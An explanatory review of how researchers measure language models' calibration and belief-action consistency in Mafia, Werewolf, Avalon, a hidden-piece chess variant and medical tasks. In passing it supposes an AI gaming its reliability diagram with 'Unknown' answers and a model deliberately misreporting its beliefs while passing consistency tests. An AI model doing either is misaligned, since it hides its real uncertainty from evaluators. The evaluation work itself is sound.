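On a reliability diagram, these points form an almost flat line that rises only at the end. A guess with a confidence of 75 was no more likely to be right than one with a confidence of 30, so differences in confidence below 80 gave almost no information about whether a guess was right. The ECE was 0.168, with an interval from 0.130 to 0.203. The Brier score was 0.283, worse than the 0.249 that the same guesses would have scored if every one had been given a confidence of 0.46.

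The Mafia won 31 of the 32 games, compared with 17 of 30 in an older set. Karpov suggests that the provider may have changed the model without changing its name, or that differences between the two sets of games may explain the gap. The model was miscalibrated in both languages, with an ECE of 0.150 in the English games and 0.189 in the Russian ones. The results don't show how a different model would do.

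Karpov relies on the temporary copies to keep the questions from affecting play. An evaluator could test for an effect directly by comparing games with and without the questions, but would detect only a fairly large one. With 120 games of each kind and each side winning about half, the 95 percent interval for the difference in win rates would extend about 13 percentage points either way. The stronger argument against small effects is that the answers never enter the players' contexts.

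Karpov acknowledges not having measured how consistently the model answers when asked the same question again, so some of the changes in suspicion described above could be random rather than responses to new messages. The top suspect changed in 48.7 percent of consecutive rankings, and about half of those changes returned to a suspect the player had dropped earlier.

Noise can also make a model look overconfident. Suppose a model writes 0.5 or 0.9 at random for every claim, and 70 percent of its claims are true. Its average answer of 0.7 is exactly right, but the reliability diagram has points at (0.5, 0.7) and (0.9, 0.7), and the ECE is 0.2. Averaging several answers to the same question would remove this error, but the error is real for someone who asks only once and sees either 0.5 or 0.9.

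The reports matched the players' votes much more often than random voting would, but the match rate depended heavily on when the players were asked. Villager-side players voted for the top suspect in their latest ranking 64.9 percent of the time when the ranking came before the vote, compared with 27.3 percent for a random vote. Rankings that came after the vote matched it 95.1 percent of the time, but a player that has just voted for Casey can name Casey as its top suspect simply because the vote is in its context.

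### What happens when "Unknown" answers are left out

Karpov's reliability diagram includes only assessments that name a role. An "Unknown" answer contains no guess to mark right or wrong, so leaving it out is reasonable, but this changes what the diagram describes. Players on the villagers' side gave this answer often at the start of the game and hardly ever later:

| Round | Judgments | "Unknown" | Accuracy of the other answers | True Mafia identified |
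|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,267 | 74.9% | 47.6% | 5.4% |
| 1 | 2,539 | 23.1% | 42.4% | 26.6% |
| 2 | 304 | 0.6% | 58.4% | 60.9% |
| 3 | 77 | 0.0% | 75.4% | 93.5% |

Round 0 accounts for 30 percent of all these judgments but only 12 percent of those that name a role. A diagram drawn only from judgments that name a role therefore gives more weight to later rounds, when the players have more evidence. It shows how reliable the model is when it names a role, but does not measure how well it understands the game as a whole.

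Allowing a model to answer "Unknown" can make its calibration look better or worse. Suppose a model answers "Unknown" for 60 of 100 players and names a role for the other 40, always with a confidence of 0.8. If 24 of those 40 guesses are right, the reliability diagram has a single point at (0.8, 0.6) and the ECE is 0.20. Now suppose the model had to guess the other 60 roles too, and got 24 right. If it stated 0.4 for each of these guesses, a second point would appear on the diagonal and the ECE would fall to 0.08. If it stated 0.7 instead, the second point would be at (0.7, 0.4), below the diagonal, and the ECE would rise to 0.26.

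Two models with the same ECE may therefore differ greatly in how often they answer "Unknown", and a model could improve its reliability diagram by answering "Unknown" whenever it would have been overconfident. Reporting the share of "Unknown" answers beside the diagram shows this. Asking for a probability for every player avoids the problem, because a model with no evidence about who is Mafia can give the share of Mafia among the remaining players as each player's probability.

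The last column of the table treats "Unknown" differently, counting every failure to name a true Mafia player as a miss, which is why the figure for round 0 is only 5.4 percent. Naming players at random would have identified a third of the Mafia players, so the low figure reflects reluctance to guess at the start of the game more than poor judgment. Better judgment doesn't explain all of the later improvement, because eliminations also reveal roles and leave fewer candidates.

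### When the speaker's own label is the reference

The game engine records who is a werewolf, but not whether a particular sentence is a lie. A werewolf can say something true, and a villager can mislead others for good reasons. *Triadic Werewolf* (Mittal, 2026) measured confidence about deception by asking the speakers themselves.

Each game had six villagers, a doctor, two werewolves and a Jester, who wins only if the others vote to eliminate it. The Jester therefore tries to look guilty, while the werewolves try to look innocent. GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B each played 20 games, with one model taking every role in a game. After each public statement, the system asked the speaker whether the statement had been deceptive. It asked every other living player the same question and had them rate their confidence from 0 to 1.

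Mittal then grouped the cases in which an observer called a statement deceptive. The hit rate is the share of these that were correct, with the speaker's own label as the reference. The number of cases is in brackets:

| Observer's confidence | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.50 | 0.27 (15) | none | none |
| 0.50 to 0.70 | 0.24 (193) | 0.33 (46) | 0.39 (435) |
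| 0.70 to 0.85 | 0.53 (578) | 0.50 (1,778) | 0.62 (3,767) |
| 0.85 to 0.95 | 0.97 (782) | 0.90 (2,282) | 0.94 (1,276) |
| 0.95 and above | 1.00 (911) | 0.99 (725) | none |

At a confidence of 0.50 to 0.70, the three models had hit rates of only 0.24 to 0.39, while a calibrated observer would be right at least half the time. These rates are inconsistent with Mittal's claim that all three models "track the diagonal in the lower bins". The next bin also lies below the diagonal for all three models, and it contains 69 percent of Llama's cases.

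Mittal correctly reports that every model's hit rate rises monotonically with confidence from 0.50 upwards. Confidence therefore helps to separate correct accusations from incorrect ones, but this doesn't show that the models are calibrated. Even if every observer's confidence were as close to the hit rate as its bin allows, the ECE would be about 0.06 to 0.08 for each model. The models were overconfident in the middle of the scale and close to calibrated near the top, although GPT-4.1 was slightly underconfident between 0.85 and 0.95.

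These hit rates measure agreement with a label that may itself be wrong. Suppose an observer's confidence of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated against the truth, but speakers mislabel 10 percent of both their honest and their deceptive statements. The hit rate would be 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, so the observer would look overconfident. Errors of this kind move hit rates towards 0.5 but not past it, so they don't explain a hit rate of 0.24 at a confidence above 0.5. That could happen if speakers often failed to admit deception. If 60 percent of the statements in that bin were actually deceptive, speakers would have to deny deception in 60 percent of those for the hit rate to fall to 0.24.

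The errors could also make the observers look better than they are. The same model produces both the speaker's label and the observers' judgments, so both may contain the same mistakes about what counts as deception. The speaker's prompt also names its role, so the labels may partly reflect a stereotype of how werewolves behave. GPT-4.1 labelled almost all of its werewolves' statements as deceptive and none of its villagers'.

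The published table also includes every observer's accusations, even those a werewolf makes about its partner, whose role it already knows. It leaves out cases where an observer called a statement honest, so it can't show how often a confident observer missed a lie. Up to nine observers judge the same statement and are scored against the same label, so the 911 cases in GPT-4.1's top bin come from far fewer separate statements.

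In a comment on the earlier Werewolf study that Mittal built on, Joshi calls the speaker's self-reported honesty a weaker standard than a fact recorded by the game. Mittal's results show how much the two can differ. DeepSeek-V3.1 also guessed the hidden roles from the public transcripts of 54 finished games, and these guesses could be scored against the game engine's record. It identified the Jester 25.1 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing at random among four roles. Mittal suggests treating the most confident accusations from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek as essentially ground truth. At most, they could be ground truth for whether the speaker admits to deception, not for whether the speaker is a werewolf.

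MafiaScope has a similar limit when it asks players what others think of them. The game engine doesn't record whether Casey suspects Jamie, so Karpov compares Jamie's prediction with what Casey reports at the same point in the game. Players predicted suspicion 1.53 times as often as others reported it. This comparison measures whether two reports agree. The ratio also depended on the confidence at which Karpov counted a role guess as suspicion, rising from 1.32 at a threshold of 30 to 3.05 at 70.

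## Uninformed baselines and the results they give in games

A player who has learned nothing about the others still knows the rules, including how many players are werewolves. In the nine-player games of Gao and colleagues, three players are werewolves. An ordinary villager with no evidence about the other eight players should therefore give each one a probability of 3/8, or 0.375, of being a werewolf.

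This forecast is constant and equal to the base rate b, so its Brier score is b(1 − b) = 3/8 × 5/8 = 0.234. A villager who always stated 0.5 would score 0.25, so a model could beat that baseline just by knowing the number of werewolves.

### Why the baseline has to change during the game

The right uninformed answer changes when players leave. If a villager dies and the game reveals the role, the surviving villager faces seven players, three of them werewolves, and should now say 3/7. The count-based prior is the number of werewolves left divided by the number of other players left. Here is how it could develop for a villager who survives:

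| Latest event | Other players | Werewolves among them | Count-based prior | Its Brier score | Brier score of a fixed 0.375 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the game | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.234 | 0.234 |
| A villager dies at night | 7 | 3 | 0.429 | 0.245 | 0.248 |
| The village votes out a werewolf | 6 | 2 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.224 |
| A villager dies at night | 5 | 2 | 0.400 | 0.240 | 0.241 |
| The village votes out a werewolf | 4 | 1 | 0.250 | 0.188 | 0.203 |

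The differences in each row are small, but they matter because the skill of many models is also small. Suppose a model makes half of its judgments when the count-based prior is 0.5 and half when it is 0.25. The overall base rate is 0.375, so the best constant forecast scores 0.234. A player who only counts who is left scores 0.219, a skill score of 0.07 against that constant. An evaluator who used the constant as the baseline would mistake this counting for insight into the other players.

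For a villager, the count-based prior never exceeds 0.5 while the game continues. The werewolves win as soon as they equal the villagers' side in number, so a game that continues with w werewolves has at least w + 1 players on the villagers' side. One of them is the villager making the judgment, so at least w of the other players are innocent. If a villager's probabilities average more than 0.5, they are too high whatever the roles are.

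The calculation also depends on what the game reveals. If the village votes someone out at random and their role stays secret, the prior for the remaining players doesn't change. A death at night does change it, even if the victim's role stays secret, because werewolves normally kill someone from the other side.

Players with private information need a separate prior. Suppose three of a seer's eight opponents are werewolves, and the seer has checked one opponent and found a werewolf. The seer's prior should be 1 for that player and 2/7 for each of the other seven. Using 3/8 for all eight would credit the seer's model with inference when it only repeated the result of its check.

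Players can also deduce some roles from public events alone. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* gives an example from Avalon, in which evil players can make a team's mission fail. Two of the five players are evil, and two missions fail, one by Alice and Bob and the other by Carol and Dave. Each pair must contain an evil player, so Eve is good, and without further evidence each of the other four has a 0.5 probability of being evil.

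Versions of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 with 8 and 70 billion parameters failed to work this out. The wrong answer printed in the paper gives every player a 0.5 probability of being evil. The probabilities add up to 2.5, although there are only two evil players, and the answer's Brier score is 0.25. A player who ignored both missions and said 2/5 for everyone would score 0.24, and the correct deduction scores 0.20. An evaluator testing whether a model learns from conversation should use 0.20 as the baseline, because the deduction requires no conversation.

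### Always naming the commonest role

When a model names a role for each player instead of giving a probability, the matching baseline always names the most common role among the other players, with confidence equal to that role's share of them. For an ordinary villager in a seven-player Mafia game, the baseline calls every other player a villager and is right half the time.

Gao and colleagues' nine-player game has three werewolves, three villagers, a seer, a witch who can save or poison a player, and a hunter who may shoot someone when they die. An ordinary villager faces three werewolves but only two other villagers, so werewolf is the most common role among the other players. Guessing that they are all werewolves is right 37.5 percent of the time. This identifies every werewolf but accuses five innocent players, whereas the baseline in the seven-player game identifies no Mafia. Accuracy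 in guessing roles therefore means little unless the evaluator also reports how often the model finds the hidden side and how often it accuses innocent players.

In Mittal's ten-player games, six players are villagers, so someone who reads the transcript and calls everyone a villager is right 60 percent of the time. This baseline is much harder to beat than the 25 percent expected from choosing at random among the four roles.

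Mittal's judgments about deception allow a similar comparison. The observer's simplest uninformed strategy is to call every statement honest, since speakers labelled fewer than half of them deceptive. These figures are calculated from the published accuracies and deception rates for each role:

| Model | Observers' accuracy | Always "honest" | Observers, villagers' statements only | Always "honest", villagers' statements only |
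|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 87% | 64% | 90% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 83% | 57% | 81% | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 76% | 58% | 74% | 94% |

The observers clearly beat the constant answer over all statements, but they do worse than it on villagers' statements because they often accuse villagers of deception that the villagers don't admit to. The comparison on villagers' statements shows where the errors are, though it isn't a fair test of an observer who doesn't know which speakers are villagers.

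### When players who know the answer share an average with players who don't

Werewolves know who their partners are, so including them in an average can improve the Brier score and the hit rate as well as the ECE. Gao and colleagues' audit of 1,080 Werewolf games shows how large this effect can be. A program tracked what each player should believe about the others' roles. In 200 games where both sides' models received summaries of these beliefs, the average Brier score was 0.160, and the top-ranked suspect was a werewolf 68.6 percent of the time.

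Against the 0.234 of the uninformed villager, a score of 0.160 would be a skill of 0.32. But the two sides contributed very differently, as separate sets of games suggest:

| Who received beliefs | Games | Top suspect is a werewolf | At least one of the top two is | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 200 | 68.6% | 82.5% | 0.356 |
| Villagers' side only | 150 | 49.3% | 77.3% | 0.043 |
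| Werewolves only | 150 | 89.9% | 89.9% | 0.803 |

Separation is the average werewolf probability given to true werewolves minus the average given to everyone else. It was 0.803 for the werewolves' beliefs and close to zero for those of the villagers' side. The werewolves' hit rate was the same for one suspect as for two, which would happen if the misses came when a werewolf had no living partner to name.

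Gao and colleagues don't report separate Brier scores for werewolves and villagers, but a rough calculation shows that the pooled score of 0.160 needn't reflect any skill among the villagers. The pooled separation of 0.356 is consistent with about two fifths of the judgments coming from werewolves. If those werewolves had perfect knowledge and everyone else stated 0.375 without inferring anything, the pooled score would be 0.6 × 0.234, or 0.14, which is better than the score in the audit.

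Separation also gives a more direct indication of the villagers' skill. For calibrated probabilities with a base rate b, the covariance between probability and outcome equals Murphy's resolution. It also always equals b(1 − b) times the separation. Therefore,

separation = resolution / b(1 − b) = skill score against the base rate

If the villagers' side had calibrated beliefs, their skill would be only about 0.04. With uncalibrated beliefs, it could be negative or somewhat higher than that, but never above 0.09.

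The hit rate of 49.3 percent looks well above chance because Gao and colleagues compare it with a chance level of about 37.5 percent, which applies only while all eight other players are alive. After one villager has died, picking a suspect at random finds a werewolf 42.9 percent of the time, and after two have died, 50 percent. Picking two suspects at random includes at least one werewolf 64 percent of the time at the start, 71 percent after one villager has died and 80 percent after two. The 77.3 percent in the table is within this range. The villagers' side also includes the seer, who sometimes knows who a werewolf is. Gao and colleagues call for future analyses to separate the two sides and calculate chance for each decision.

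Karpov calculates the chance baseline for votes in an earlier set of Mafia games from the players still alive. A random choice among them would have matched the top suspect 23.5 percent of the time, compared with 16.7 percent when all seven players are alive.

Yang and colleagues avoid the pooling problem by questioning only village-side observers. They use each model's earlier belief as the baseline for the effect of an accusation. Across 1,224 messages, a direct accusation by a villager moved the average model's belief about the accused 0.98 points towards "wolf" on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.74 points for an accusation by a wolf. When the observer already trusted the accuser, the shifts were almost equal, at 0.94 and 0.96.

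An observer who trusts two accusers equally can't react differently to them based on roles it doesn't know. The mistake that Yang and colleagues describe as uncritical credulity may therefore lie in whom the models trusted beforehand.

### Beliefs kept outside the language model

The audit's Brier score measures the program that kept the beliefs, not probabilities that the language model stated. The program updates them by hand-written rules. For each public event, such as a player claiming to be the seer, it multiplies three numbers: the weight of that kind of event, the direction in which it points for a given role, and the credibility of the speaker. It then adds the product to the log-odds of the role:

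log-odds after = log-odds before + weight × direction × credibility

If a player starts with a werewolf probability of 0.375 and the product is 0.5, the probability rises to about 0.50. Gao and colleagues chose the factors by hand and say that the method does not guarantee calibration. So even a good Brier score for the villagers' side would not have shown that DeepSeek's chat model, which played all the roles, could state calibrated probabilities.

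The Avalon paper takes a similar approach in its system, GRAIL. The system tracks beliefs with a factor graph, which represents how the hidden roles depend on one another and on the events of the game. The graph uses a neural network trained on more than 100,000 games. The language model reads the chat and classifies only whether suspicion of a player should be higher, lower or the same, because, according to the paper, language models often struggle to interpret and generate numbers. GRAIL converts these answers into a prior of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, where β starts close to 0 and grows as the game goes on.

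GRAIL's beliefs aren't quite probabilities either. For each player, its algorithm compares the most probable set of roles in which that player is evil with the most probable set in which the player is good. At the start of GRAIL's six-player games, a good player faces five others, two of them evil, and all ten possible pairs are equally likely. The best set of roles with Ann as evil is exactly as probable as the best one with Ann as good, so the comparison gives 0.5, although the probability that she is evil is 0.4 because she is in four of the ten pairs. The beliefs can still rank suspects well. GRAIL's side won 75 percent of its games on average against other programs, but that doesn't show that its beliefs are calibrated.

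*Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (2025), a study of a small version of Mafia, reports a constant baseline for a statistical model that predicts how often the Mafia will win in configurations of players that weren't used to fit it. The model's Brier score is 0.0073, compared with 0.0312 for always predicting 0.5. Both scores are far below 0.25 because the study compares the forecasts with win rates over many games instead of single wins and losses. If the Mafia wins 60 percent of the games in one configuration, a forecast of 0.5 has a squared error of only 0.01. The average win rate would be a stricter baseline than 0.5, unless the two are equal.

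### A chess game with a hidden royal piece

Joshi compares a language model's stated probabilities with an uninformed baseline that changes during the game. In his chess variant, a player wins by capturing the opponent's hidden royal piece, called the Regent. Each player can first transfer royal status away from the king on the fourth turn, and again after 15 more moves. The software records every transfer, so Joshi can check afterwards where the Regent was on any turn.

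Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model from Google, played 80 games in two batches against a chess program. With every move, the model listed squares where the opponent's Regent might be and gave a probability for each. The program followed the same rules throughout and didn't react to these probabilities.

The baseline is a uniform prior over the opponent's surviving pieces. It gives each piece a probability of 1/16 while all sixteen are on the board and 1/8 when eight are left. Joshi recalculated it after every move by either side.

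He first compared the probability the model had stated for each square where it captured a piece with whether the Regent was there. In the first batch, none of the 22 captures with a stated probability of 0.5 or more took the Regent, and in the second, 1 of 40 did. Together that is 1 in 62, or 1.6 percent (95 percent interval 0.3 to 8.6 percent), whereas a calibrated model would have taken the Regent in at least half of these captures.

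The model's Brier score for captures was 0.1445, about seven times the uniform prior's 0.0203, which gives a skill score of about −6. The same Brier score would be good for a villager in Werewolf. The interval for the ratio of the model's score to the prior's runs from 3.8 to 15.9. The two batches had almost the same ratio, 7.13 and 7.09, so the result probably isn't due to a few unusual games.

Even the uniform prior was too high for captured pieces. It never falls below 1/16, so the pieces that weren't the Regent account for about 0.004 of its score. The rest of the score is small enough that at most two or three captures in 100 could have succeeded. The high-confidence captures, with a success rate of 1.6 percent, therefore did no better than captures in general, and the model's high confidence seems to have carried no information about where the Regent was.

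Joshi also scored the model's beliefs on all turns, whether or not it captured anything. He compared every square the model named in a usable reply with the Regent's actual position. From the eighth half-move (one player's turn) onwards, the model's Brier score was worse than the uniform prior's by 0.059 in the first batch and 0.070 in the second. From the fourteenth onwards, the gap was about 0.10 to 0.11.

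An earlier analysis included the opening moves and found no difference between the model and the uniform prior. The Regent is always the king during those moves, so a model that knows the rules easily beats the uniform prior. These easy cases hid the model's later errors, just as werewolves' beliefs can hide the villagers' lack of insight.

### How far the chess result goes

Captures are a selected sample because players capture exposed pieces, which are less likely to be the Regent. The uniform prior doesn't account for this, so it isn't the best possible baseline for captures. But the model could see which pieces were exposed and chose the capture itself, so it could have accounted for the selection by lowering its probability for an exposed piece. The comparison over all turns avoids this selection, although it scores only squares that the model chose to name.

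It also covers only usable replies, whose share fell from 85.6 percent in the model's first 25 moves to 47.8 percent in the next 25, so the results give more weight to the early part of each game. The share also fell in an ordinary chess game with no hidden Regent, from 85.8 to 65.7 percent, so part of the decline is unrelated to tracking a hidden piece. An evaluator could replace unusable replies with the uniform prior, much as a missing answer to a yes-or-no question can count as 0.5.

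Only Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite received the full test. For four other configurations, Joshi reports just the captures with a stated probability of 0.5 or more:

| Model | Token limit per reply | Captures that took the Regent | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,096 | 1 of 62 | 1.6% | 0.3–8.6% |
| GPT-5 mini | 4,096 | 2 of 14 | 14.3% | 4.0–39.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4,096 | 7 of 24 | 29.2% | 14.9–49.2% |
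| Gemini 3 Flash | 16,384 | 4 of 10 | 40.0% | 16.8–68.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4,096 | 4 of 8 | 50.0% | 21.5–78.5% |

The interval for Flash-Lite doesn't overlap with those of the three other Gemini configurations, so Flash-Lite clearly did worse. The samples are too small to rank the other four configurations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash with the shorter limit appear overconfident, since their intervals end below 50 percent, but the results in the last two rows are compatible with good calibration. The table can't show whether any of these four configurations would beat the uniform prior over all turns.

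Flash-Lite was also the worst-calibrated of the fifteen models in ConfidenceBench, a benchmark that doesn't involve hidden pieces. Joshi argues that general overconfidence doesn't explain his result, because about 99 percent of the gap between the model's Brier score and the baseline's came from the high-confidence captures. He reasons that a model with poor calibration overall would show the gap in its other predictions too.

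That argument is weak because the Brier score penalizes confident errors heavily, which is enough to concentrate the gap in this way. When almost no captures succeed, nearly all of the excess error has to come from high probabilities, whatever caused them. The other models' results are better evidence that the problem isn't limited to Flash-Lite, but they don't show that hidden information causes it.

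The task may also have been close to impossible. Once the rules no longer determined the answer, no predictor that Joshi tested reliably beat the uniform prior, not even a purpose-built tracker with access to the game's internal state. When a predictor was given the information that a transfer had happened, its top three guesses included the new Regent 83.1 percent of the time, compared with 37.5 percent for a simple baseline. But the chess program timed its transfers almost at random, so this ability was of little use without a way to predict when a transfer would happen.

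The study therefore can't show that the model missed clues a better player would have used. A negative skill score against the uniform prior is evidence of overconfidence here, rather than of poor inference. The model could have matched the baseline on every turn by dividing 1 by the number of the opponent's pieces.

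## Whether the stated probability is what the model acts on

In the game Werewolf, a model may state a probability of 0.2 that a player is a werewolf, then vote as if it had said 0.8. Measuring calibration can't detect this, because it compares the stated probability only with the outcome. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) raise the possibility in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* that a stated probability is only text, unconnected to any decision the model makes. A model can also state a badly calibrated probability when its decisions or internal activations contain a better estimate.

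### Coherence and calibration are independent

A model's actions are consistent with its stated probabilities if those probabilities would justify the actions. Suppose a model can bet that a player is a werewolf, gaining 2 points if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Its stated probability justifies accepting the bet if that probability is above 1/3.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Stated probabilities | 0.6 for all 100 players | 0.6 for 50 players, 0.2 for the other 50 |
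| Actual werewolves | 20 | 30 of those at 0.6, 10 of those at 0.2 |
| ECE | 0.40 | 0 |
| Bets accepted | all 100 | only the 50 at 0.2 |
| Points | −40 | −20 |
| Points if the bets had followed the numbers | −40 | +40 |

Model A bets according to its stated probabilities and loses because they are wrong. Model B's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, and a user who bet according to them could win 40 points, but the model loses 20 because it does not act on them. Recalibration would help model A, which should decline every bet once 0.6 is replaced with 0.2, but it would not help model B.

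*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found models that resemble model B. Their stated confidence was often useful or calibrated, but they kept answering questions even when the instructions penalised errors heavily. If a wrong answer loses nine times as many points as a right one gains, for example, a model should answer only when its confidence is above 0.9. The models scored many points lower than they would have if their stated confidence had determined when they abstained.

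*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026) describes a pattern closer to model A. A stated probability that tracks the model's commitment to its answer may predict whether the model will keep that answer, but be a poor predictor of whether the answer is right.

### One degree of belief behind 16 answers

Smolin and Wilder tested whether a single number per case could account for all of a model's answers about that case. They used 500 cases in each of three domains: patients who might have chronic kidney disease, Werewolf transcripts, and social-science experiments whose results the model had to predict. Nine models answered 16 prompts about each case. One prompt asked for a probability, two asked for a choice among five levels of likelihood, and 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to vote against Jamie in Werewolf if this were the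 last vote of the game. Every prompt included an instruction to reason before answering.

Smolin and Wilder assumed that each case has one hidden degree of belief, z, between 0 and 1, on which all 16 answers depend. For a yes-or-no decision, they used

log-odds of acting = α + β × log-odds of z

Each prompt has its own α and β, and β is positive, so a stronger belief z always makes the model more likely to act. With α = 1.39 and β = 2, for example, the model acts 20 percent of the time when z is 0.2, half of the time when z is 1/3, and 80 percent of the time when z is 0.5. The stated probability sets the scale of z, because the fit requires the stated probability to equal z on average. The fit doesn't use the outcomes, so a model could do perfectly on this test while giving high probabilities to the wrong players.

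After fitting these values on most of the cases, they used some of the answers for each remaining case to infer its z, then predicted the other answers. They mainly measured concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions ordered correctly. Chance gives 0.5. The most capable models reached 0.8 to 0.95, and weaker models scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number or more flexible curves barely changed the predictions.

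For the best models, the stated probability alone accounted for over 90 percent of the predictive performance of the full fit. This percentage is a ratio of concordances, each measured above the chance level of 0.5. If the full fit had a concordance of 0.92 and the stated probability alone had 0.89, the ratio would be 0.39/0.42, or 0.93. It doesn't mean that the stated probability predicts 90 percent of decisions correctly. For weak models, the full fit was less accurate, and the stated probability accounted for a significantly smaller share of its performance.

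This is good evidence that a strong model's stated probability is connected to its decisions, but the test is easier than playing a game. The prompts are one-off questions about a transcript, and four of the 13 decisions come with a probability threshold, so a model can work out a probability and compare it with the threshold. In actual play, Karpov's Mafia players often voted for someone other than their top suspect, and Gao and colleagues' Werewolf audit found low consistency between players' actions and the beliefs that a program kept for them.

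Smolin and Wilder also excluded cases in which any of the 16 answers was unreadable. This left 63 percent of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B, compared with over 99 percent for the two GPT-5.6 models, so the weaker model's results come from a more selected set of cases.

### The same decision in three forms

Twelve of the decision prompts come in matched sets of three. In one set, the model should act if the probability is at least 1/3, or decide on a bet that gains 2 points or loses 1, or treat a miss as twice as costly as a false alarm. These are the same decision for anyone who maximises expected points. With a gain of r points and a loss of 1, the bet is worth accepting when

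rp − (1 − p) > 0, that is, when p > 1/(r + 1)

If an event has probability p and a miss is r times as bad as a false alarm, the expected loss is rp from not acting and 1 − p from acting, so acting is better when p is above 1/(1 + r). Smolin and Wilder set r to 2, 4, 9 and 19, which gives thresholds of 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 percent.

For each prompt, the fitted α and β give the model's threshold, the degree of belief at which it was as likely to act as not. Of the three models whose results Smolin and Wilder plotted, GPT-5.6 Terra had the thresholds closest to the instructed ones. The two weaker models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 32B, had different thresholds for equivalent prompts. Weaker models often needed a stronger belief to accept a bet than to act under the other wordings, though Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could justify this caution.

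They conclude that weaker models can have degrees of belief that guide their answers without holding them as probabilities. A model that accepts the 2-point bet only when its belief is above 0.6 is entirely predictable and could have perfect concordance. But it turns down every bet on a player to whom it gives a probability between 1/3 and 0.6, although by its own probabilities it should accept. High concordance therefore doesn't rule out frequent conflicts between a model's stated probabilities and its bets.

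Predictions of the strongest models' answers also remained highly accurate when the fit used two of the three wordings, or two of the three domains, and was tested on the third. Such predictions were much less accurate for weaker models.

### Bets against the model's own forecast

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, tested whether models' bets match their probabilities. They obtained seven models' probabilities for questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, then showed the models the market's probabilities and asked them to bet up to $100. A model that gives an event a probability of 0.6 should bet on it if the market's probability is 0.4 and against it if the market's probability is 0.8. No model bet on the side implied by its own probability more than 79 percent of the time, and GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini often bet on the opposite side more than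 half of the time.

Most of the models understood the task. When the question was whether a fair coin would land heads, all except Gemma 2 9B always chose the right side. Random noise doesn't fully explain the conflicts either, because each model's choice of side was highly correlated across two versions of the betting instructions.

Seeing the market's probability might have changed the models' beliefs. A forecaster who respects the market should move towards its probability, which would justify a smaller bet. A bet on the opposite side would be justified only if the forecaster moved past the market's probability, although a model that moved close to it could easily end up on either side.

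Pal and colleagues ran two other tests. In the first, the models answered trivia questions and could use a search tool if they were unsure. The models generally searched more when their confidence was low, but the relationship was moderate, and for Mistral Small's stated probabilities it was close to zero. In the second, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model should give up its low-confidence answers more readily than its high-confidence ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did this best, while the two Gemini 2.5 models did no better than the small open models. Pal and colleagues measured confidence in this test from token probabilities and repeated samples, so the results are weak evidence about stated probabilities.

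Calibration correlated only weakly with consistency (0.17 on average), although a correlation across only seven models is very imprecise. Stated probabilities were much better calibrated than token probabilities (ECE of 0.127 against 0.428) but less consistent on average (0.361 against 0.472). The consistency comparison isn't quite fair to stated probabilities, because only the average for token probabilities includes the user-challenge test.

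Pal and colleagues think that the elicited numbers may not capture the belief a model acts on, and that a model may have no fixed belief to capture. Their results don't necessarily contradict Smolin and Wilder's. Pal and colleagues tested older models and counted every bet on the wrong side as a failure, whereas Smolin and Wilder's concordance doesn't penalize a misplaced threshold. But Gemini 2.5 Pro, a strong model when Pal and colleagues tested it, was sometimes less consistent than much smaller ones, so capability alone doesn't guarantee consistency.

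### Decisions that contain more than the number

Yamin and colleagues developed a test that doesn't require knowing the model's objective. If the stated probability contains all the information the model uses to decide, then among cases with the same stated probability, the decision should give no further information about the outcome. They call this sufficiency.

Suppose a model states a probability of 0.3 that each of 100 patients is ill, and 30 of them are, so its stated probabilities are calibrated. If it diagnoses 40 of the patients as ill and 24 of those are, then 60 percent of the patients it diagnosed are ill, compared with 10 percent of the others. The model stated the same probability for every patient, but its diagnoses separate the ill from the healthy well, so a better estimate than the stated one must have influenced them.

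Yamin and colleagues applied the test to four models on four medical tasks: heart disease, diabetes, fever in children, and crying in children. They asked for the probability and the diagnosis in separate conversations, and the model could decline to diagnose. All 16 combinations of model and task failed. Recalibrating the probabilities didn't help, which makes sense because recalibration only relabels the numbers. In the example above, changing 0.3 to any other value would still give all 100 patients the same number.

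The failures were often small. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability reduced the squared error in predicting the illness by about 15 percent on average for Llama 4 Scout, and by about 5 or 6 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. The interval for the improvement lay entirely above zero in only eight of the 16 combinations.

Yamin and colleagues also tested whether a higher stated probability shifts the model towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. Nine of the 16 combinations clearly met this condition, and one, Llama on fever, clearly violated it. The other six were compatible with it, but their intervals included zero. They proved that a model that passes both tests is indistinguishable, on those cases, from a roughly rational agent that holds the stated belief, but they point out that a model that deliberately misreports its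 beliefs could still pass.

A model's decisions can be consistent with its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other. The probability it gives that a patient is ill should equal the average of the probabilities it would give after learning another fact, such as whether the patient smokes, weighted by the probability it assigns to each possible answer. If it gives smokers 0.5 and non-smokers 0.1, and assigns a 25 percent chance to the patient being a smoker, its probability of illness should be 0.2. The models typically violated this rule by much more than a statistical baseline did, and those that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this one.

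### Half of the variation comes from the reasoning

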